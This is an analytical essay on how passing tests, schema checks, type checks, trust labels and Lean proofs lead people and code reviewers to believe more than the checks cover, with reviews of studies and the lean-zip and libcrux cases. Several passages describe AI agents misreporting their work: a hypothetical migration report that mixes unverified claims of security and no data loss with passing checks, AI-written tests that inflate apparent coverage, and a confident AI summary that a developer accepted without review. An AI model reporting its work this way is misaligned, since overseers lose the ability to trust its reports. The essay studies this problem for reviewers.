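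Readers apparently took a missing warning to mean that fact-checkers had looked at the headline and found nothing wrong. This reasoning would be sound if fact-checkers examined everything. But Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* that people can produce false stories faster than fact-checkers can disprove them, so many stories without a warning have not been checked.

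Pennycook and colleagues also tried marking some headlines as verified, and this counteracted the extra belief in unmarked ones. With warnings alone, readers could assume that any headline without one was true. The verified labels probably helped by making it more obvious that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI-generated pictures. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, six with real photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw a label on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

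Both labels lowered the ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. Seeing labels on some images raised the ratings of unlabelled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, where a higher rating would have been a mistake. The rise for AI images could have been chance, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two rises differed.

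Some increase in belief was justified, because half of all the pictures were real, but with three of the fakes labelled, six of the remaining nine were real. Someone who judged by those numbers alone would have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was real from 50 to 67 percent. The participants didn't know the numbers and could also judge the pictures by eye, so a 17-point increase is too high a standard for them. Still, an increase of two points is little evidence that they read too much into missing labels. The greater concern, as Pawelczyk and colleagues argue, is that a small increase in belief could matter when it applies to every unmarked fake on a social network.

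"AI-generated" and "Misleading" had equal effects, even though one label describes how someone made the picture and the other warns that it may deceive. Participants seem to have treated both as a general signal to be careful. People may pay equally little attention to the wording of a favourable label. Their willingness to rely on a label also depends on its past accuracy. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a 2025 user study of AI labels on images, found that trust in the labels was fragile once some images carried the wrong one.

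If a warning on one headline makes unmarked headlines look better, a seal on one product should make unsealed products look worse. de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found this effect with AI systems in *Beyond Black Boxes*. In their third study, 846 people in a sample designed to represent the UK population rated two fictional systems. Those who saw a system with a "trustworthy AI" label expressed less trust in the competence of an unlabelled one than those who saw no label at all. The experimenters had explicitly told participants that the unlabelled systems had not received a certificate, so participants didn't have to notice the missing label themselves.

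Hodge's investors showed the opposite effect, since they seem to have found the letter more credible because it appeared beside audited accounts. The two results are compatible. The accounts and the letter came from one company, and a reader could easily think of them as one thing, while the AI systems were separate products and the experimenters had stated the status of each. The migration report is closer to Hodge's materials, with one author, one page and no line marking where the checks end. I therefore expect its four passes to make "the change is secure" seem more credible, though an alert reader might wonder why that claim has no check.

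### Why some AI labels raise trust and others don't

Several experiments have failed to find that a label showing that a system passed a check makes people trust it more. Such a label should increase trust if people generally read too much into passed checks. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 (the paper's abstract gives €10,000 by mistake) and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. About a quarter of them had a human adviser. The others had an AI adviser called FinBot, which came with no assurance, with a certificate from the German inspection company TÜV, or with a notice that it had been formally verified.

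On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with formal verification. This is more informative than many null results because the spread of the answers implies that the verification notice probably increased trust by no more than about 0.1 points, if at all.

The investment results are less clear. The median was €50,000 with no assurance or with the certificate, and €65,000 with formal verification. But many people chose round sums, which can make a median jump, and the averages were much closer, at about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000. None of the differences was statistically significant. Detecting a true difference as small as the one between the highest and lowest averages would take roughly 800 people per group, and Tausch and colleagues had about 130. They suggest that the label may have influenced people's behaviour without their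 realising it, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

Formal verification did raise people's average rating of their own understanding of FinBot, from 2.95 to 3.30 out of 5. Tausch and colleagues welcome this, but the notice gave almost no information about how FinBot worked, so part of the gain in understanding may have been an illusion.

The notice also covered more than the kind of proof the paper describes. That proof would establish that every risk-averse customer gets a low-risk portfolio, whatever else they enter. Participants read that FinBot "reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver", which many customers would take to include making money. The proof wouldn't cover returns, so a participant who trusted FinBot no more than before wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

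Tausch and colleagues then told participants how the investment had turned out, which had a far larger effect. People who learned of a gain of 10 percent a year rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for those who learned of a loss of 3 percent a year. In both cases, the experimenters had mentioned market conditions as one reason for the result.

An earlier study that shares one author with the FinBot experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), also found little effect from seals. Seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, although trust rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants wanted verification most but understood verification seals least, and a reader who doesn't understand a seal can't tell where its scope ends.

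The bacteria study had a more mixed result. According to OwnYourAI, participants initially trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones (3.53 versus 3.19). After they had used the system, its reliability mattered most to their trust, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. An unreliable system also fell further short of people's expectations if it was certified, which lowered their trust. Yet certification helped people follow an unreliable system's advice when that advice was correct, so a certificate that makes people less watchful can still improve some of their decisions.

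*Beyond Black Boxes* found the clearest increases. In the first two studies, de Almeida and colleagues described MyJob, a fictional system that decides which job applicants to interview, and showed some participants a "trustworthy AI" label. The second study also tested a version that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The third study used both MyJob and a music recommender. The table gives the results for trust in a system's competence alongside those from the other two experiments.

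| Experiment | Label | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tausch and colleagues, 520 people | Formal verification of an AI financial adviser | Down 0.12 on a 5-point scale, could be chance |
| Bacteria study in OwnYourAI, 644 people | Certificate for an image-checking system | Up 0.34 before use, no direct effect after |
| de Almeida and colleagues, study 1, 128 people | Simple "trustworthy AI" label | Up 0.95 on a 7-point scale |
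| Study 2, 232 people | Simple label, or label with principles | Up 2.06, or up 2.63 |
| Study 3, 846 people | Label with principles | Up about 0.8 |

The increases of more than two points probably overstate a label's effect. The same simple label had less than half that effect in the first study, and both studies recruited people through social media and direct messages. The third study, which had the most representative sample, used the more detailed label and still found an increase of only about 0.8 points. But even this smaller increase is hard to reconcile with FinBot's result, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

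The text participants read about the labels may explain more of the difference. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, the label made the very broad claim that the AI was trustworthy, and it came with an explanation. In the third study, participants read that experts at a specialist foundation had checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group. FinBot's TÜV notice, by contrast, warned that certification did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and its verification notice warned that a proof did not ensure proper standards and processes. A label that calls a system trustworthy ought to raise overall trust more than a narrower assurance followed by a warning.

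The comparison groups differed as well. In the third *Beyond Black Boxes* study, people without a label were told that their system had not received one, which may have lowered their trust and widened the gap. People whose FinBot had no assurance were told nothing about assurance, and may have assumed that a bank would have checked its own product. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first *Beyond Black Boxes* study also found an increase, and it doesn't describe telling its unlabelled group that their system had no label.

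Trust in the issuer probably matters, given the result of *In seal we trust?*, but it doesn't fully explain why the results of these experiments differ. TÜV is well known in Germany, yet its certificate didn't help FinBot, while the foundation behind the MyJob label was fictional.

Tausch and colleagues mention another possibility, that labels raise trust only in systems people don't already trust much. Hiring software might fit that description better than a bank's adviser. Yet participants in the third *Beyond Black Boxes* study trusted the music recommender's competence more than MyJob's, and the label had about the same effect on both. Scharowski (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, though, found larger effects when more was at stake, so the evidence conflicts.

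The effect of a label can fade because people gain experience with the system. Once people had seen the bacteria system make mistakes, or FinBot make or lose money, they had more vivid evidence than the label. Experience can't explain why FinBot's labels had no effect at the start. Reviewers of a single code change may be like the participants who hadn't yet used the system, since the change has no track record when they have to decide.

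Most of these studies can't show whether anyone thought a label covered more than it did, because they measure trust in the system as a whole. Someone might trust FinBot no more after reading about the proof and still believe, wrongly, that the proof covered investment returns. Someone else might trust MyJob more, but only for the qualities that the experts had checked. The null results are therefore evidence against the idea that every label raises overall trust, but not against the kind of misreading that Google found with the lock.

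Some of the individual questions come closer. The *Beyond Black Boxes* questionnaire asked whether MyJob "cares about my well-being", in a set of questions about goodwill and integrity. The label raised scores on this set by 0.84 to 1.97 points across the three studies. A panel of experts can check whether hiring software meets a list of criteria, but it's hard to see how the software could pass a test of caring about an applicant. Even so, a label as vague as "trustworthy AI" makes it easy to assume that the software does care.

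A single word can have a similar but weaker effect. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) compared the two words in a preregistered experiment and found no difference in most ratings, including general trust and the car's perceived ability. However, participants rated the "trustworthy" system as more benevolent and easier to use.

### How far lay readers stand in for expert reviewers

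Experts should misread familiar marks much less often than the public does. A software engineer knows that a type checker doesn't measure speed, and a security specialist knows that a lock icon doesn't show that a shop is trustworthy. The 89 percent of Chrome users who misunderstood the lock is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate among professional reviewers. Tausch and colleagues similarly suggest that professionals who buy AI advisers for banks might respond more strongly to formal verification than FinBot's customers did, because they understand its value.

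Expertise is often narrow, though. The engineer reviewing the migration may have written thousands of tests without reading a Lean proof, and might treat the lemma much as FinBot's customers treated their notice. Ordinary people can also separate some questions that a label combines. Scharowski's interviews suggested that certification labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about a model's performance were harder to address.

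Knowing what a mark means does less to keep readers from ending their search too early, because that mistake comes from misjudging how much to look at. The aviation studies described earlier found that training and experience gave pilots limited protection. Reviewers face consequences that people choosing an imaginary investment don't, and past failures may have taught them which parts of a passing report to distrust. But if most changes that pass the tests turn out to be fine, experience could instead teach reviewers to trust those parts.

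Blending is the hardest of the three to predict. Hodge's investors had to remember which of two short documents the auditors had covered. A reviewer may read a report over several hours, with interruptions, and find checked and unchecked statements in the same paragraph. Someone who knows exactly what each check covers could still forget which claims were checked. An experimenter could test this by giving experienced reviewers a report like the agent's, taking it away, and asking them to sort its claims into checked and unchecked.

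## Software review: passing tests, type checks, valid schemas and verified code

A software reviewer has an advantage over someone looking at a seal on a website, because the schema, type declarations and tests are usually in the same codebase as the change, and the reviewer can open them to see roughly what a pass covers. The reviewer of the migration report has little reason to do so, because a sentence beside each result already seems to settle the matter.

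### Faults that pass the migration's checks

Suppose the company is in a legal dispute with one customer, and its lawyers want that customer's records left in the old database for now. The configuration file has a field for the number of any customer whose records should stay. The agent should have entered 48213 but entered 48231, another customer's number. The schema requires a five-digit whole number, so the file passes. The migration then moves the records the lawyers wanted left in place and leaves the other customer's behind. The report's line "the configuration file is valid against its schema" is true, but a reviewer who takes "valid" in its everyday sense will assume the settings are right. Someone could catch the error only by comparing the number with the lawyers' request.

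The type check misses a different kind of fault. The application grants access to accounts through a function that takes an account number and then a user number, both whole numbers. The migration code passes them in the wrong order, so instead of giving user 310 access to account 7725, it gives user 7725 access to account 310. The call still passes the type check because both values are whole numbers, and below that result the reviewer reads that "the change is secure". The type checker would have rejected the swapped call if the programmers had declared account numbers and user numbers as separate types. How much a type check covers therefore depends on how finely the programmers divided their types, which a one-line result doesn't show.

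The tests miss a fault because the test database is too small. The script copies customers in batches of 1,000, and each batch after the first starts one row too late. The test database holds 600 customers, so every test finishes within the first batch. The real database holds 50,000, so the migration drops 49 of them. The lemma doesn't rule out this loss, because the merge function keeps every customer number it receives but never receives these 49. The reviewer sees 212 passing tests and, a few lines below, the sentence "no data is lost", which neither the tests nor the lemma establishes.

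Mistakes like this are common enough to appear in advice to reviewers. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns about code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong". Its examples include a missing permission check on a branch that no test reaches, timing faults that appear only at scale, and off-by-one errors in pagination, which are the same kind of mistake as the batching error.

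### How closely reviewers read the tests

A reviewer who opened the migration's tests might notice the size of the test database within minutes. It is harder to establish whether reviewers open the tests, but their comments give some indication. On GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing code, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and reviewers can comment on individual lines before someone merges it.

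In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026), Sun, Wu and colleagues studied 68,892 pull requests from six large open-source projects, repeating an earlier study of a different review platform. When a pull request changed both tests and production code (the code that users run), reviewers commented on 36 percent of the production files and 27 percent of the test files. The first comment was on production code in about three quarters of these pull requests.

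Sun and colleagues also examined what happened when each project adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests automatically and shows the results beside the pull request. If a visible pass reassures reviewers about the tests, comments should shift away from test files. To measure this, they divided the odds that a production file received a comment by the odds that a test file did. Across all six projects, the change in this ratio at adoption could easily have been chance (p = 0.537). They then excluded VSCode, a code editor whose reviewers had placed only 236 of nearly 25,000 comments on test files. Among the other five projects, the ratio rose by about 39 percent at adoption (p = 0.007), with no significant trend afterwards. Because they excluded VSCode after seeing how unusual it was, the p-value overstates the strength of this result.

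The results differed between projects. In Pandas and Spark, two tools for data analysis, reviewers commented on a smaller share of changed test files after adoption, and in Spark the share kept falling. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the monthly median was at or near zero both before and after, so it could hardly fall. In equal samples from before and after adoption, comments about defects in tests fell from about 28 to 14, but the overall mix of topics did not change significantly (p = 0.184). The paper's abstract overstates these results when it describes a "sharp pivot toward production code".

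Even the declines in Pandas and Spark are hard to attribute to reviewers seeing a passed check. Both projects already ran automated tests on other services, so reviewers had seen passes before GitHub Actions arrived. A missing comment also doesn't reliably show inattention, since a reviewer who reads a test and finds nothing wrong may write nothing.

Older studies suggest that a pass can make reviewers more active. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018), a study of automated builds, in which a server compiles a change and runs its tests, suggests that reviewers may feel more confident reviewing code that already passes. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that reviewers participate more when builds pass. However, *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021) found that automated checks partly replace the role of comments in decisions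 about whether to merge.

These findings can all be true if reviewers treat a pass as a condition for starting a review. A change that fails its tests will probably need rewriting, so reading it closely is a waste of time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 66.5 percent said they wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its automated checks before they began a detailed review. That is a sensible use of a pass and involves no scope creep, though it could still occur later, when the reviewer decides how much to read.

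### What reviewers say a pass is worth

Respondents to the same survey rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once its automated checks had passed. The table shows the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely" for changes written by people and for changes written by AI.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
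| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

These answers count against the idea that reviewers treat a pass as general approval. Few respondents would accept a performance or security change because it passed, and two of the three surrounding claims in the migration report are about performance and security. The differences between the two columns are less certain, because respondents always answered about human-written changes first and the question about AI changes specifically mentioned a human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

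The figures for new tests are more worrying, because a passing new test shows only that the code and the test agree, and both may contain the same mistake. New tests also determine what later test runs will check. If the agent had added the migration's 212 tests in an earlier pull request, most respondents would probably have accepted them without asking about the size of the test database. One respondent had stopped merely skimming such additions after finding that AI-written tests often check things that can't fail while making coverage look perfect.

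*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same survey, reports what most often convinces reviewers that they have verified a change enough to approve it. For human-written changes, the most common answer was tests covering the risky behaviour, chosen by 41.0 percent. For AI-written changes, only 23.8 percent chose it, while 55.2 percent wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves. Only 15.0 percent said they would trust AI output on complicated logic because its tests passed. The option about tests mentioned the risky behaviour, so those who chose it were already thinking about what the tests covered, whereas a green mark in a busy queue doesn't remind reviewers to consider this.

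Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants. All but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only 25.0 percent said they read every line before running it, while 30.2 percent said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. Such questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to what reviewers do.

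The near-universal figure counts anyone who had accepted such a bug even once, so it is less alarming than it looks. Most programmers have probably done the same with colleagues' code, which the survey didn't cover. The answers about reading are more informative. Developers who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a rank correlation of −0.53), though people who consider themselves careful may also remember fewer of their mistakes. About 10 to 13 percent of developers with up to seven years' experience read every line, compared with half or slightly more of those with at least eight years.

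Most of these developers (73.3 percent) checked AI code by running it and looking at the output, while 26.7 percent used unit tests. The code that caused trouble often worked in a quick demonstration and failed elsewhere. In one case, a fix had silently disabled the validation of users' input. In another, the two halves of an application were no longer compatible in the data they exchanged. One developer only skimmed a change before merging it because the AI had supplied a neat summary of the unusual cases it claimed to handle, and said afterwards that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me". That developer relied on the agent's account of its own work rather than on a passed check.

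Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from a study of reviewers' comments than it supports. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the new functions in a pull request resembled functions already in the codebase, using the closest match in each of 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI. These matches averaged 0.29 for AI agents and 0.15 for people, on a scale where higher means more alike, so the agents were more often rewriting something that already existed. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, because two copies of a correct function both pass.

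Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier over reviewers' comments on a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' changes contained less anger, disgust, fear and surprise than comments on people's changes, and more joy, sadness and neutral language. They suggest that reviewers are less vigilant about duplication when code looks right and passes its tests.

That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare reviewers who saw a pass with reviewers who didn't, or check whether anyone noticed the duplicated code. Reviewers may simply have less reason to get angry with a machine. The classifier was trained on general English and may misjudge technical comments. GitHub says this research found that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agents' code, but the classifier measured only the tone of their comments.

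### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown human reviewers identical changes and varied only whether they saw that the tests had passed. Without one, nobody can say how much a pass alone changes a reviewer's belief in the claims that accompany it. Changes that pass their tests are usually better than changes that fail, so reviewers who treat them more leniently may be responding to the code. Projects also choose when to adopt automated checks, often while changing other things, so comparing reviews before and after adoption may not isolate the effect of the checks. Surveys ask reviewers to imagine a pass without the hurry and distraction they would normally face.

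Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) came close to running this experiment in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*. They gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security faults, each with two proposed repairs. Participants rated how confident they were that each repair removed the fault, preserved the program's existing behaviour and needed no further changes, and then chose one. The experimenters then told them, falsely, that a person had written one repair and an AI system the other, and let them choose again. AI systems had written both. Some participants switched to the repair labelled as human, though most did not mention who had written the code.

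The experimenters told everyone that both repairs compiled and passed the relevant tests, and varied only the label saying who wrote each repair, so the results can't show how the pass itself affected reviewers. A further experiment could keep the label fixed and vary what reviewers are told about the tests. One group would learn that the repairs had passed, another that nobody had run the tests, and a third would hear nothing about tests. The existing question about whether a repair preserves the program's behaviour would then measure how much a pass makes reviewers believe about behaviour the tests didn't cover. A record of which files people opened would show whether they stopped searching early. Comparing the third group with the other two would show whether reviewers take the lack of any mention of tests as a bad sign.

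Other experiments have varied the stated source of a change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes how Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022) sets out a design for testing whether reviewers can spot wrong repairs and whether being told that some came from a specialised security tool sways them. That label is closer to a seal of approval, but it still describes the tool that made the repair, not a check that the repair passed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study of AI reviewers in which telling two models that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their judgments.

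The best experimental evidence that passing code can mislead people comes from debugging. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, gave 40 developers real defects to fix from open-source Java projects. For some tasks the developers had only the project's tests. For others they also had a suggested repair that made every test pass. The repair was either correct or "deceptive", meaning that it passed the tests but didn't make the program do what it was supposed to do.

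A correct suggestion multiplied the odds of fixing the defect by about 141, while a deceptive one cut them by 65 percent. If half of the developers would fix the defect with tests alone, about 26 percent would fix it with a deceptive suggestion. Experienced developers were affected about as much as novices.

Eladawy and colleagues show that people do worse with wrong code that passes the tests than with no suggested code. Part of the harm may have come from the suggestion itself, because a wrong repair points a developer to the wrong place and supplies an idea that is hard to set aside. It might do this even if the developer knew nothing about the tests, so how much the pass contributed to the harm remains unknown.

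### The lean-zip case

A machine-checked proof can cover every input, including those no test author thought of. Readers therefore have more reason to trust what it covers, which makes it more important to know where its coverage ends. In April 2026 a blogger tested where coverage ended in lean-zip, a program that ten AI agents had written and proved in Lean. The program reimplements zlib, a widely used data compression library, and also handles archive formats such as ZIP.

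kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces one of lean-zip's main theorems. In ordinary notation it reads:

*For every byte array d smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes and every compression level l, decompress(compress(d, l)) succeeds and returns d.*

Under the theorem, lean-zip loses no data when it compresses something within the one-gigabyte size limit and then decompresses the result. The theorem covers only the output of lean-zip's own `compress`, so it gives no assurance about what happens when the program opens a file that an attacker wrote by hand.

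The blogger had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, look for faults in the code by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. The blogger first removed all the theorems, specifications and documentation, thinking that an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. No second agent reviewed the code with the theorems included, so the exercise doesn't show whether removing them made a difference.

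Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. It used tools that detect illegal uses of memory and wrote 48 hostile files based on known weaknesses in zlib. It found no memory faults in the verified application code, but it found four inputs that caused crashes, which the blogger traced to two bugs.

One bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code, partly written in C++, that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. This total is held in 64 bits, so a total of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps round to a small number. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value that fits, the total wraps to 23. The program then has a 23-byte buffer but can read far more data into it, which could overwrite neighbouring memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if it lists an entry's size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. When the blogger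 wrote, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was awaiting approval.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. That code reads the size of an entry from the file's header and tries to allocate that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A tiny file whose header lists an entry of several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and crash. The standard program `unzip` compares the two sizes first. Lean-zip's proofs did not cover the archive reader.

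Both bugs lie outside what the proof covers, but assuming that it rules them out is a different mistake in each case. A reviewer who expects the archive reader to be safe is extending a proof about the compression code to the whole program. A reviewer can also overlook the trusted base, which includes the runtime, and expect the running program to be safe from the overflow, even though the theorem is still true when the runtime is faulty.

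The blogger at kirancodes.me had studied the code closely enough to find which parts were verified, but still described the whole package as verified. The blogger's account of the setup states that only verified code remained after the theorems and documentation were removed, so any bug would be an error in verified code. That remaining code included ZIP archive handling, and later in the post the blogger explains that the archive reader "has zero theorems".

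The clean result for the application code is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the proofs than it first appears. Lean normally manages memory for the programmer, so Lean code without theorems would also avoid most of the memory faults common in C programs. Claude, which had no information about the proofs, attributed the clean result to Lean's type system and its rules for recursion. An unverified compression program in Lean would have made a useful comparison. The tools also checked mainly for crashes and misuse of memory, whereas the theorem is about getting the right data back.

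### Earlier faults around verified code

The comparison that lean-zip lacks exists for CompCert, a compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They found bugs in CompCert's front end, which was unverified at the time, but none in its verified optimisation stages. They did find bugs in the corresponding stages of the ordinary compilers, so the lack of any in CompCert's is good evidence that the proofs made a difference.

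In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16. Eleven were in the layer connecting the verified code to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that keep the computers in agreement, which were the main subject of the proofs.

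Most of these bugs arose at the boundary between verified and unverified code. For example, the verified code might rely on the layer below to deliver a message intact, which it sometimes didn't do. A list of verified and unverified files wouldn't reveal these faults, because each file may look reasonable by itself but depend on something the other doesn't do. The two bugs in the verification tools were faulty checks, so rereading the code at the boundary wouldn't have revealed them.

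The 16 bugs show where a reviewer with limited time should look first. They don't show how common faults are in verified systems, because Fonseca and colleagues searched where they expected proofs to stop holding.

### The libcrux dispute

Developers of verified software often answer such findings by pointing out that they had documented the limits of their proofs. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen gave this answer after the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux, the company's cryptographic library. Nine were in code that Cryspen had not verified, but the other four were in specifications or proofs belonging to the verified part.

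This is a reasonable defence of the proofs for the nine. If the documentation said that a piece of code was unverified, a fault there contradicts no theorem, and a user who believed that the proofs covered it had assumed that proofs of one part applied to the whole. Whether Cryspen encouraged that belief is a separate question. People choosing a library may see the word "verified" in its description and never read the page that lists the exceptions, much as the shoppers in the food experiment looked only at the front of the package.

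The defence does not work for the other four faults, because they were in the verified parts. A user who had read the documentation and relied only on those parts would still have been relying on faulty work. If a specification contains an error, a proof can be valid but establish the wrong property, a problem that machine-checked mathematics shares. Kobeissi also reported some of his findings after Bhargavan's reply, so the reply can't count as an answer to those.

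Kobeissi compared libcrux with AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library. Amazon publishes a table of the functions it has verified in AWS-LC, with the processor type and caveats for each. Users can look up the function they intend to call instead of working out from a general description whether the proofs cover it. AWS-LC also contains plenty of unverified code, so the difference is how easily users can tell which code has been verified.

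### Blaming the proof for faults outside it

Readers can also make the opposite error and treat a fault outside the proof's scope as a failure of the proof. Commentators complained that the headline of the lean-zip post encouraged this. "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug" sounds as though the proof was wrong, but both bugs were in code it didn't cover. The post explains this in its conclusion, which many people won't read because they see only the headline.

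The headline is reasonable from a user's point of view. Someone whose computer crashes on a 156-byte file doesn't care which parts of the program had theorems. If its promoters called the whole program verified, as the post suggests they did, then a crash anywhere in it refutes their claim, though not the proofs that Lean's kernel accepted.

How much a fault should lower trust in the rest of a program depends on who introduced it. The missing size comparison in the archive reader is some evidence that lean-zip's developers, in this case AI agents, paid too little attention to hostile files, so it should make a reviewer more suspicious of their other unverified code. The overflow is in the Lean runtime, which they didn't write, so it is no evidence about them. It should worry the developers of every Lean program that takes array sizes from untrusted files.

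Someone investigating the migration could easily make the same mistake. When 49 customers turn out to be missing, the engineers may remember that the report contained a proof about preserving data and first look for an error in the lemma. They would find none, and their time would be better spent on the copying script. They might also decide that proofs aren't worth the trouble and drop the lemma from the next migration, losing the only result in the report that held for every pair of lists meeting its condition.

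## Machine-checked mathematics: the proved statement and the claimed theorem

The lemma in the migration report is one line long, so a reviewer who opens it can see within a minute that it covers only customer numbers. Mathematicians who read Lean proofs also have to compare a formal statement with a claim in words, but the formal statement may rest on thousands of lines of definitions, and the claim may be a famous theorem. In autumn 2026, AI companies gave them hundreds of these comparisons to make at once by releasing papers and Lean code together.

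### What Lean's kernel certifies

The kernel certifies only that a formal statement follows from the given definitions and axioms. An author can leave a gap by writing `sorry` where a proof should go, and the file will still compile. But Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, and as *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains, a reader can find it by printing the axioms a theorem depends on.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims that Lean has checked a theorem, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Two lines of code define a statement called `FermatsLastTheorem`, which reads in ordinary notation:

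*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. If a, b and c are all zero and n is 3, both sides of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ equal zero, so a Lean version that allows zero is false. The code still compiles, because defining a statement doesn't assert that it is true.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that weakens the statement is more dangerous. Suppose the author had remembered to exclude zero but had accidentally required n to be a multiple of four. The statement would then be true, and Fermat's own argument about fourth powers would prove it. Lean would accept that proof under the name Fermat's Last Theorem. For disproofs, the more dangerous mistake is one that makes the statement too strong, because it is then easy to refute.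 Someone trying to settle Fermat's Last Theorem could use the zeros to refute Xena's version, and Lean would accept the refutation.

Definitions can hide mistakes too. Functions in Lean return a value for every input, so Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, supplies default values where mathematicians would leave something undefined. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. But the equation always has a solution, x = n and y = 0, so no such n exists and r is undefined. Mathlib defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so r = 1 and Lean accepts the proof.

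Bastounis and colleagues generalize this example and prove that no program can decide in every case whether such a number exists, even one that could tell whether any other program will ever stop. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. But their result concerns an infinite family of equations, so it gives little idea of how often an AI system will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

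### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI offered Lean formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the repository's caution that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A reader might infer that the formalised results have no issues, much as readers of news headlines took a missing warning to mean that a story was true.

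By Xena's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. In some cases the code proves only intermediate results, and the post's author suspects that OpenAI published while some formalisations were incomplete.

Paper 194, one of these, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture concerns local rings, which are algebraic objects that describe a shape near a single point. A local ring's multiplicity is a whole number that measures how far the shape is from being smooth there. Roughly, the conjecture states that multiplicity never falls when one local ring extends another in a well-behaved way. The paper claims to prove this without restrictions on dimension or on the kind of numbers involved. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an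 impressive achievement in itself.

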